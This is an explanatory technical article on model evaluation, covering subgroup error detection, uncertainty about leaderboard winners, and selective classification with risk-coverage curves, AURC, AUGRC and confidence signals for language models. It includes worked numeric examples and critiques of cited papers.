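In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree split in 4.8% of simulations when the model had no weak subgroup and in 94% when predictions were very inaccurate for some groups. When the errors were small, the tree rarely identified the attributes responsible for them, so a tree without splits is weak evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

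The six heart-attack models had similar overall AUROCs, roughly 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated, but the trees identified groups with large errors. One of the more detailed models predicted too few deaths among 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no history of cardiovascular disease. It predicted too many among 5,993 US patients, most of whom had no signs of a severe heart attack. Most of the groups were defined by three or more attributes, so a breakdown by age or sex alone would not have isolated them.

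Neher and Wolfson checked the results by assigning the held-out patients to the same groups and measuring the errors again. They report that the errors in the two sets of patients were highly correlated, though the strength depended on the model and on the minimum group size, which they suggest setting at about 50 patients. The correlation is good evidence that the trees found real patterns, because chance differences would not reappear in new patients. However, it doesn't show that the errors were as large as they first seemed. If every error were half as large in the held-out patients, the correlation would be perfect. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates from the search exploratory. The held-out patients also came from the same trial, so the check doesn't show whether the groups would have the same problem in a hospital today.

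### Is the top model really the best?

Picking the top model on a leaderboard creates the same problem as picking the worst subgroup. Suppose ten models each answer 1,000 questions. One has a true accuracy of 81% and the other nine have 80%. If the chance errors in their scores are independent, the 81% model will come first only about 28% of the time. The confidence interval for a model's score covers only that model's accuracy, so it doesn't give the chance that the leader is better than all the others.

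*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measures how often the reported winner is the best model. It uses simulated data modelled on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compares openly available language models. When the simulation drew new sets of prompts, the model in first place was the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Those rates don't measure how much worse the reported winner was than the best model. If the top models are nearly tied, a user who picks the wrong one may lose almost no performance.

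The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single winner. Its method, Multiple Comparisons with the Best, resamples the prompts many times, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together, to estimate how much the gaps between models depend on which prompts were in the test. A model is excluded from the set only if it trails by more than chance is likely to explain, after allowing for the number of models compared. In the paper's tests, the set contained the best model at least 95% of the time. On the six tasks based on the leaderboard, it contained between 8 and 35 models.

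*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops a range for each model's rank and tests the method on results from 395 models. The ranges are designed to stay valid no matter how often an evaluator checks the results as they arrive. A buyer can use either kind of result to rule out clearly weaker models, then choose among the rest by price or by testing them on its own tasks. *The Leaderboard Lottery*'s method needs only each model's score on every prompt, so leaderboards that keep those scores could adopt it without running new tests.

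## What does a risk-coverage curve show?

A risk-coverage curve plots a model's error rate on the questions it answers (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage). The evaluator produces the curve by raising or lowering the confidence required to accept an answer. This lets the model decline some questions, whereas an accuracy score normally comes from a test in which it has to answer all of them.

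### From character readers to deep networks

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated recognition as statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. For example, a machine can reject a smudged character and leave it for a clerk to read.

In 1970 Chow described the best rejection rule for a machine that knows the true probability of each possible answer. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the likeliest answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should:

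answer if p ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise reject

If an error is five times as bad as a rejection, d is 0.2, and the machine answers whenever p is at least 80%. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and someone has to decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies which combinations of error rate and coverage a classifier can achieve, called the risk-coverage trade-off, without assigning a cost to each rejection. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener found cost models unsuitable because the cost of a rejection is often hard to quantify. Under their approach, a developer might allow at most 2% error, for example, and want the classifier that answers the most inputs within that limit. *Optimal strategies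 for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, to distinguish it from Chow's cost-based model.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved their results for noise-free problems, where one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Suppose the true rule is "positive if the measurement is above c", for some whole number c between 0 and 100. The training data include a negative case at 40 and a positive one at 47, with nothing in between, so any c from 40 to 46 fits. The rules that fit all agree on measurements up to 40 and from 47 upwards, so the classifier answers there, always correctly, and abstains from 41 to 46.

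When the set of candidate rules is finite, the share of inputs this strategy rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can become useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener found a case, for classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line or flat surface, in which ruling out all errors means rejecting every input.

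Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to already trained networks. The user chooses an error rate, and the method rejects enough inputs to stay below it. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as wrong only if the true label was missing from the network's five best guesses. The guarantee accounts for chance variation in the labelled images used to set the threshold, but not for new images that differ systematically from them.

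### Ten ranked answers

A selective predictor has three parts: a model f that produces an answer, a confidence score s and a threshold τ. For an input x, it works like this:

give the answer f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise abstain

For a test set of N inputs, each threshold produces two numbers:

coverage = answers given / N

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Suppose model K answers ten questions, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. All are correct except the 4th, 8th and 10th. Each time we lower the confidence threshold a step, we accept one more answer.

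| Coverage | Answer admitted | Wrong so far | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | right | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
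| 100% | wrong | 3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Plotting the fourth column against the first gives K's risk-coverage curve. Its right-hand end is the ordinary error rate, 30%, the only point on the curve that an accuracy score gives. If K abstains on its three least confident answers, the error rate on the rest falls to 14.3%.

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate. Lowering K's coverage from 70% to 40% removes three right answers but keeps the error in 4th place, so K's error rate rises to 25%. This can happen in real systems too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested a system in which a language model breaks a scientific question or claim into conditions and a second model checks each condition against the evidence. On the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, the error rate was 0.6 to 4.5 points higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six language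 models tested. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it was 9 to 11 points lower at 80% coverage. The PubMedQA differences are small, and they are not six independent results because all six systems used the same questions and checker.

Only the order of the confidence scores affects the curve. If K halved every score, its answers would stay in the same order, and a threshold half as high would accept the same ones. Tied scores limit which points on the curve a threshold can reach. If K gave its first five answers a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.6, a threshold could produce only two results: 20% error at 50% coverage or 30% error at full coverage. Language models asked for their confidence often repeat a few round numbers, so evaluators should check which points on a smooth-looking curve are reachable.

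The same ranking gives K's AUROC. Three right answers rank above the error in 4th place, six above the error in 8th and seven above the error in 10th. The right answer ranks higher in 16 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

### The perfect-ordering bound

With seven right answers out of ten, the best possible ranking puts all seven first. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the coverage, the lowest possible selective risk is:

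0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a

At 80% coverage, for example, even a perfect ranking would leave K with one wrong answer among eight, an error rate of 12.5%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance from this bound at each coverage the selective classification gap. K's gap is 25 points at 40% coverage, 12.5 points at 80% and zero at 90%. It is zero at 90% because K's last-ranked answer is wrong, as it would be in a perfect ranking.

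The bound is hard to reach because it assumes a confidence score that identifies exactly which answers will be wrong. Part of the gap between a model's curve and the bound may therefore come from labels or outcomes that nobody could predict, as well as from poor ranking. A bound based on accuracy alone also doesn't show how close a real score could get.

### One number for the whole curve

To compare many confidence scores, researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. The commonest is the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). If Rₖ is the selective risk among the k most confident answers, then:

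AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N

For K this is 0.153. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.065. A score unrelated to correctness would give 0.30 on average, because the expected error rate would be 30% at every coverage.

Papers compute the area in different ways. Abdaljalil and colleagues joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Using that method from 10% to 100% coverage gives 0.138 for K instead of 0.153. The difference shrinks in large test sets, but readers should check the method before comparing values from two papers.

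The AURC depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence ranks the answers. To isolate the ranking, Geifman and his co-authors subtracted the AURC of a perfect ranking. The result is the excess AURC, which for K is 0.153 − 0.065, or 0.088. Rabanser and Papernot point out that the excess AURC equals the selective classification gap added up over all coverages.

The excess AURC works well when the answers stay fixed and only the confidence scores change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the 2018 paper improved one confidence score by combining values from snapshots of the network saved during training. This reduced the score's excess AURC from 0.0351 to 0.0046. The network's answers stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from ordering them better.

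Excess AURC, the gap between a score's AURC and that of a perfect ranking, is less reliable for comparing models with different accuracy. In a large test set, a model with accuracy a has an AURC of 1 − a + a ln a if its confidence score ranks answers perfectly, and 1 − a if the score is uninformative. An uninformative score therefore has an excess of −a ln a, which is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%. The second value looks much better, although neither score helps decide when to abstain.

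### The case against AURC

Suppose model L gives the same answers as K, except that the error in 4th place is now in 1st place and the three right answers above it each move down one. AURC more than doubles, from 0.153 to 0.337. An error in place t raises the selective risk at every coverage from its own place to the end, so its contribution is:

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)/N

With ten answers, an error in 1st place adds 0.293 to AURC, one in 4th place adds 0.110 and one in 10th place adds 0.010.

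The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is an error rate that weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with a lower confidence score. The weights average 1. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the most confident 1% has 4.6, and one at the edge of the most confident 0.1% has 6.9, ten times the weight at the median.

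Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. It describes the risk of an answer that has already passed the threshold and ignores the inputs that did not. For judging a whole system, they prefer the risk that any given input leads to a wrong answer that the system lets through. They call this generalized risk:

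generalized risk = wrong answers given / N = coverage × selective risk

At 10% coverage, L's selective risk is 100%, but its generalized risk is 10%, because one input in ten gets a wrong answer. Unlike selective risk, generalized risk cannot rise as coverage falls.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. For K, generalized risk is 0 up to 30% coverage, 0.1 from 40% to 70%, 0.2 at 80% and 90%, and 0.3 at full coverage. Joining these points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives an area of 0.095, so averaged over all coverages, 9.5% of inputs would lead to an undetected wrong answer. For L, AUGRC is 0.125, so it also rises when the error moves, but much less than AURC does.

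With a for accuracy, Traub and colleagues derive an exact link to the two familiar measures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For K, the first term is 5/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.05 and the second is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, which add up to 0.095. The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is and it has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half when they put this in words.)

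The formula ensures that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, but AURC may not improve in such cases. Model M, in the table below, gets six of ten questions right.

| | Places of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Model L | 1, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.337 | 0.125 |
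| Model M | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.200 |

M is less accurate than L, and its confidence ranks answers no better than chance. M still has a lower (better) AURC than L because its first three answers happen to be right.

Traub and colleagues then compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. On five of the datasets, the three best methods changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. The rankings were stable under both measures across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so noise in the test data alone does not explain the changes.

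Their clearest case comes from CIFAR-10. One method trains the network with an option to abstain. Another switches off random parts of the network and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. The first had higher accuracy and ranked its answers better, but among the 13 methods it came 8th by AURC, while the second came 5th. By AUGRC, the first came 3rd and the second 7th. The first method made 446 errors, and the four most confident ones produced large peaks at the low-coverage end of its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so a wrong label can make a model's AURC much worse.

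On the original versions of all six test sets, the methods ranked first by AURC were also first by AUGRC, so a researcher looking only for the best method would have made the same choice with either metric. The order of the runners-up often differed between the two metrics.

### Should a confident error count for more?

Luo, Wu and colleagues defend the heavier weights in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). As the threshold rises, low-confidence answers soon drop out of the accepted set, while high-confidence answers stay in. L's most confident answer is wrong, so no threshold can remove that error without making L abstain on everything. A doctor who accepts only that answer is not helped by the fact that L made few mistakes relative to all the cases it could have answered.

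This is a good argument for looking closely at confident errors, but a weaker one for AURC's particular weights, which come from treating every coverage level as equally important. Risk at 1% coverage counts as much as risk at 99%, although few people would deploy a system that answers only 1% of its inputs. The weights also emphasize the low-coverage end, where there are the fewest answers and a single wrong label can distort the measured risk most.

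Selective risk tells a patient who has received an answer how often such answers are wrong. A hospital that expects 10,000 cases a year can multiply generalized risk by 10,000 to estimate how many undetected errors to expect. The patient and the hospital both need the risk at the threshold the hospital will use, which the area under either curve doesn't provide.

### Curves that cross and the choice of an operating point

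A model whose curve is below another's at every coverage is the better choice whatever the threshold, but the curves often cross. Suppose model N also gets seven of ten questions right, with its errors 2nd, 9th and 10th in the confidence ranking.

| | Error at 30% coverage | Error at 70% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 0% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 0.153 | 0.095 |
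| Model N | 33.3% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 0.224 | 0.105 |

K has the better result on both areas. But if a company needs the model to answer 80% of its questions, N makes half as many mistakes as K, provided the pattern holds in a larger test. K is better for a company that would rather answer few questions and get them right. When curves cross, users need to know where they cross and on which side of that point their own coverage will fall.

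An operating point is one chosen position on the curve. Evaluators can report it in two ways:

- **Error at a fixed coverage.** This suits a user with limited staff. If people can review only a fifth of the cases, the model has to answer the other 80%, and K's error rate there is 25%.
- **Coverage at a fixed error rate.** This suits a user with a safety limit. At a limit of 5% error, K can answer 30% of the questions. At 15% it can answer 70%, even though its error rate is above 15% at 40%, 50% and 60% coverage. A search for the threshold therefore has to check the whole curve and not stop at the first failure.

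A user who can say how bad an abstention is relative to an error can use Chow's costs to choose a point on the curve. If an error counts as 1 and an abstention as d, the total for K's ten questions is 7d at 30% coverage, 1 + 3d at 70% and 2 + d at 90%. The total is lowest at 30% coverage when d is below 0.25, at 70% when d is between 0.25 and 0.5, and at 90% when d is between 0.5 and 1.

The area under the curve is still useful when nobody knows the operating point yet, for example when a researcher is developing a confidence score for many possible applications. If the researcher can rule out some coverages, Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area only over the rest.

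### Why the left end of the curve is noisy

Selective risk at low coverage is estimated from few answers. K's error rate at 30% coverage is zero, but that coverage includes only three answers. A model with a true error rate of 63% would still get all three right 5% of the time.

Estimates of selective risk are still imprecise at low coverage in much larger tests. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the selective risk is 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.9 percentage points at full coverage, ±5.9 at 10% coverage and ±8.3 at 5% coverage. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs at least 59 answers, all correct. That is 5.9% coverage on this benchmark, so at lower coverage it can't establish an error rate below 5% with that confidence, even if every answer is correct.

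A threshold chosen because it does well on the curve tends to look better than it really is (the optimizer's curse), so developers should measure the error rate and coverage at that threshold again on new questions.

### Three models with nearly the same accuracy

Luo and colleagues show that a risk-coverage curve can provide much information that accuracy alone does not, though its left end may establish little. They trained the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three different rewards. The questions came from a version of HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The model had to state its confidence with every answer.

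The first method rewarded right answers and ignored confidence. The second also subtracted the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which encourages calibration. The third, the researchers' own, targeted AURC. It ranked 1,536 answers at a time by confidence, then rewarded each right answer and penalized each wrong one by an amount that depended on its rank, from less than 0.001 for the least confident answer to about 7.9 for the most confident.

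On HotPotQA test questions, these were the results:

| Reward | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Confidence ranking | 0.44 | 66.0% | 63.2% | 57.2% |

The researchers report that the three models were about equally accurate when they had to answer every question. Abstaining barely changed the first model's accuracy, which stayed within a 4-point range across all three coverage levels. To see why, the researchers compared the models' stated confidence on questions that all three got right and questions that all three got wrong. The first model's confidence averaged 1.00 on the former and 0.98 on the latter, while the third model's averaged 0.89 and 0.52.

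They then tested the models on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing examinations. All three were between 57% and 59% accurate, so a leaderboard would have shown a near tie. The researchers set a target of 75% accuracy, chose each model's threshold on 1,272 questions and checked it on another 1,273. The first model never reached the target. Even its completely confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time.

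The other two reached the target on the first set of questions, but by answering very few of them. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reward | Right answers when choosing the threshold | Right answers on new questions | Coverage on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and calibration | 17 of 21 (81.0%) | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 1.4% |
| Confidence ranking | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 3.0% |

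The counts are too small to support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that only their method met the target with reasonable coverage. The 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 88% for the calibration method and 64% to 89% for theirs. Both intervals include the 75% target, so either method might truly meet it or miss it. On HotPotQA, the ranking method leads at all three coverages, which is better evidence that training for AURC improves the curve.

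In the MedQA test, the ranking method had the best curve of the three, but it declined 97% of the questions at the required accuracy. Luo and colleagues note that optimising AURC, the area under the curve, doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular error rate. They used a small model and expect a stronger one to answer more questions at the same target.

### What the curve still averages over

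Each point on the curve is an average over all the inputs the model answers at that threshold. With the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier example, model B, which is weak on rare questions, answers every common question and no rare ones. Its coverage is 90%, and its selective risk is 14%, compared with an overall error rate of 20%. The overall curve shows only these combined figures, but a separate curve for each subgroup would show that B answers no rare questions.

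The curve also depends on the benchmark's mix of questions and its testing conditions. If half of a user's questions were rare, B's coverage at the same threshold would fall from 90% to 50%. A different prompt or another run could change both the answers and the confidence scores, and a curve from one run doesn't show by how much.

Selective risk normally counts all errors equally, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a misspelt name. The definitions by El-Yaniv and Wiener and by Traub and colleagues let evaluators instead assign a penalty to each error. Evaluators then need to know those penalties, and this difficulty led researchers away from Chow's model.

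Finally, the curve doesn't show what happens to the inputs the model declines. If a person handles them, then:

overall error rate = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × person's error rate on the declined inputs

At 70% coverage, K answers seven of every ten questions, gets one wrong, and passes the other three to a person. If the person gets 20% of those three wrong on average, the overall error rate is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 16%. If the questions K declines are also hard for people and the person gets half of them wrong, the overall error rate is 25%, not much better than the 30% if K answered every question.

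## How well can a model's failures be predicted?

At 80% coverage, a quarter of model K's answers are wrong. A perfect ranking of the same answers, with every correct one above every wrong one, would reduce that to an eighth. The difference is called the selective classification gap, and Rabanser and Papernot trace it to five possible sources: unpredictable labels, limits of the model, poor ranking, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes training problems and changed conditions.

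### Five sources of the gap

If Δ(c) is the measured gap at coverage c, their result is an upper limit:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c) + ε_stat + ε_misc(c)

In words, the gap is at most the sum of five errors.

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_Bayes | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
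| ε_approx | How far the model falls short of that classifier on the accepted inputs | A larger or better model |
| ε_rank | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A better confidence score |
| ε_stat | Chance error from a finite test set | More test items |
| ε_misc | Incomplete training, and differences between training and test data | Longer training, data from the new setting |

Let q be the chance that the model's answer to a given input is right. Then:

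ε_rank = average q over the inputs with the highest q − average q over the inputs accepted

ε_stat = C√(log(1/δ)/n)

Both averages in ε_rank cover the same number of inputs. In ε_stat, n is the number of test items, C is a constant, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. ε_stat is the same at every coverage, which is too optimistic because chance error grows as coverage falls.

The paper's definition of ε_approx also needs a correction. It sets ε_approx to the difference between the chance that the model is right and the chance that the label is 1, which is zero whenever the model answers 1. Suppose the label is 1 for 40% of inputs, nothing in the input helps predict it, and the model always answers 1. At 40% coverage, the perfect-ordering bound is 100% and the model's accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 60 points. The terms as defined in the paper add up to only 40 points, all from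 ε_Bayes. The best classifier would always answer 0 and be right 60% of the time. Redefining ε_approx as the model's shortfall in accuracy from that classifier adds the missing 20 points.

With this correction the limit is valid but loose. ε_Bayes and ε_approx together count every error among the accepted answers, so they are already at least as large as the gap before ε_rank is added. The terms are therefore not shares of the gap, and a developer can't read them as a budget. The proof contains a more useful equality:

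gap = (perfect-ordering bound − best accuracy that any ranking of the inputs could reach) + ε_rank

Suppose half the labels in a test set are clear and the model gets them all right, while the other half are coin flips. Overall accuracy is 75%, so at 75% coverage the bound is 100%. The best possible confidence score would accept all the clear inputs and half of the coin flips, giving 83.3% accuracy. No score can close the 16.7-point gap between that and the bound. An uninformative score would give 75% accuracy, which adds 8.3 points of ranking error.

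If labels are fully predictable and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the first part of the equality is zero and the whole gap is ranking error. This is true even for a weak model, because its low accuracy has already lowered the bound.

### Experiments on each source

Rabanser and Papernot first used an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, where they could control the noise. As they made the crescents overlap more, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell at every coverage. In CIFAR photographs labelled by several people, the accuracy-coverage curve was also worse for the images on which the labellers disagreed most. The photographs are weaker evidence about label noise, because an image that confuses people may also be hard for a model for other reasons.

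To test the effect of the model's limits, they compared a simple classifier with a small neural network on the crescents, and three networks of increasing size on photographs of objects and cars. The larger networks had smaller gaps.

A test of ranking compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The baseline was the network's highest class probability. Temperature scaling, which rescales that probability, improved calibration but barely changed the gap. A training method that relabels uncertain images reduced the gap slightly. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced it most.

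To test changed conditions, they sheared, rotated and shifted the crescents, added blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs, and ran a tumour detector on slides from another hospital. The gap grew with the severity of the change. They ran no experiment that isolated sampling noise.

They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The confidence score was the probability of the first word or word-piece of the answer. The larger model had a smaller gap, measured by excess AURC, and they take this as evidence that capacity matters. But even an uninformative score has a smaller excess AURC when accuracy is higher, so the last two columns adjust for this using the formula −a ln a from the discussion of AURC.

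| | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of an uninformative score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

By this measure, the larger model's confidence ranked its answers no better than the smaller model's did. The larger model had a smaller gap because it made fewer mistakes.

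The type of question made a much bigger difference. The 4B model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. An uninformative score has an excess AURC of at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so token probability was close to useless on the low-agreement questions. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to label noise, but low agreement could also mean the questions are hard.

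### Why rescaling confidence leaves the curve unchanged

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Applying any increasing function to every score can therefore change the threshold for a given coverage, but not the selective risk at that coverage.

Temperature scaling is an increasing function of this kind when there are two classes. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the conversion. If m is the lead of the higher logit over the lower one, then:

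confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

| Lead of the higher logit | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 58% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 73% |

Raising T to 3 makes an overconfident classifier more modest, but the order in each column is the same.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher confidence at T = 1, 57.6% to 51.2%, but the second does at T = 3, 42.8% to 41.1%. They argue that such swaps must be very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because one such temperature between the old and new settings is enough for a pair to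 swap. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small in practice.

Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every answer within a range of scores the same value, which erases the order of those answers.

A model can also be well calibrated without ranking its answers well. Like model B with its constant 80%, a model that gets 70% of its answers right and reports 70% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts all of its answers or none. A second model with the same accuracy reports 55% when it is right and 54% when it is wrong, so it is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 55% accepts only its right answers.

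| | Calibration error | AUROC | Error at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 70% on every item | 0 | 0.5 | 30% on average, with ties broken at random |
| Reports 55% when right, 54% when wrong | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0% |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The second model's confidence scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but they completely separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

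Recalibration is still worthwhile for users who need real probabilities, such as those applying Chow's rule, which compares the chance of an error with the penalty for a rejection. It can also improve the ranking if it uses more information than the score. Model B's AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.67 when it gave common and rare questions different confidence scores. That adjustment isn't an increasing function of the old score, because answers that had all scored 0.8 received two different values.

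### Confidence signals for language models

A language model's answer is a string of words, so there is no single class probability to use as its confidence. Researchers use four main substitutes.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer | Access to those probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Nothing extra |
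| Agreement | Ask several times and count matching answers | Several runs per question |
| Trained probe | Predict correctness from the model's internal state | An open model and labelled examples |

For a multiple-choice question, token probability can be the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens or take their geometric mean. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.67. The product penalises long answers. Both measures also depend on wording, because a model may give a fact a high total probability but divide it among several ways of stating that fact.

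Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it depends heavily on how the model was trained. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model rewarded only for right answers was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The same base model, when trained to rank its answers, was much less confident when it was wrong.

To measure agreement, suppose an evaluator asks for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The agreement is 70%. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count together. An evaluator can then compute the entropy of the groups:

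entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

Entropy is 0 when every answer has the same meaning, and a higher value means less confidence.

Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that the model repeats. If model E, which always fails the same questions, gives the same wrong answer each time, its agreement is 100% on both right and wrong answers. Checking agreement works much better for model F, which has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. There is a 94% chance that at least three of its five runs will be right, so an answer that differs from the majority is probably wrong.

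A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers inside its network while it processes a question. The researcher records these for many questions, notes which answers were right, and fits weights w and a constant b:

chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here z is the list of activations. Rabanser and Papernot tested a similar idea on image classifiers, using a small neural network in place of this formula. It took 512 internal numbers and predicted whether the classifier would be wrong. They compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence:

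advantage = squared error of the classifier's confidence − squared error of the probe

On CIFAR-10, the advantage stayed close to its starting level throughout training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for ordinary class probabilities, with or without temperature scaling, but barely grew for the deep ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot treat a large advantage as a direct measure of ranking error. However, squared error also depends on calibration, so a probe can gain an advantage just by correcting overconfidence. The advantage remained large after temperature scaling, which suggests that ranking errors also contributed.

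Comparisons on language models don't yet show which signal is best. On Gemma 3 4B, Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five fine-tuned copies ranked answers better than token probability from one copy, on both ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Temperature scaling again improved only calibration. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues compared all four signals on the same model and questions. *PredictaBoard*'s review of earlier work (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Pawitan and Holmes found that confidence values from different methods correlated poorly with each other and only partly indicated whether an answer was right. The review adds that training on human feedback, which is common for chat models, can make such signals less reliable.

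Results also vary between domains. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested improved in discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA. According to *PredictaBoard*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they would succeed on a question, and the predictions were satisfactory except on novel tasks. A company therefore has to test a predictive signal on its own questions before relying on it.

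### Predicting failure before the model answers

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates whether a given model will succeed on a given item. Developers can build one without access to the model's internals:

1. Run the model on a large set of questions with known answers and mark each result right or wrong.
2. Turn the text of each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar questions have similar numbers.
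3. Fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the embedding.
4. Test the classifier on questions that it didn't see in step 3.

The company can then reject a question, or send it to a person, without paying for an answer that is likely to be wrong. An assessor that never sees the answer also can't be misled by a persuasive one. But it has less information than a person or program that checks the finished answer.

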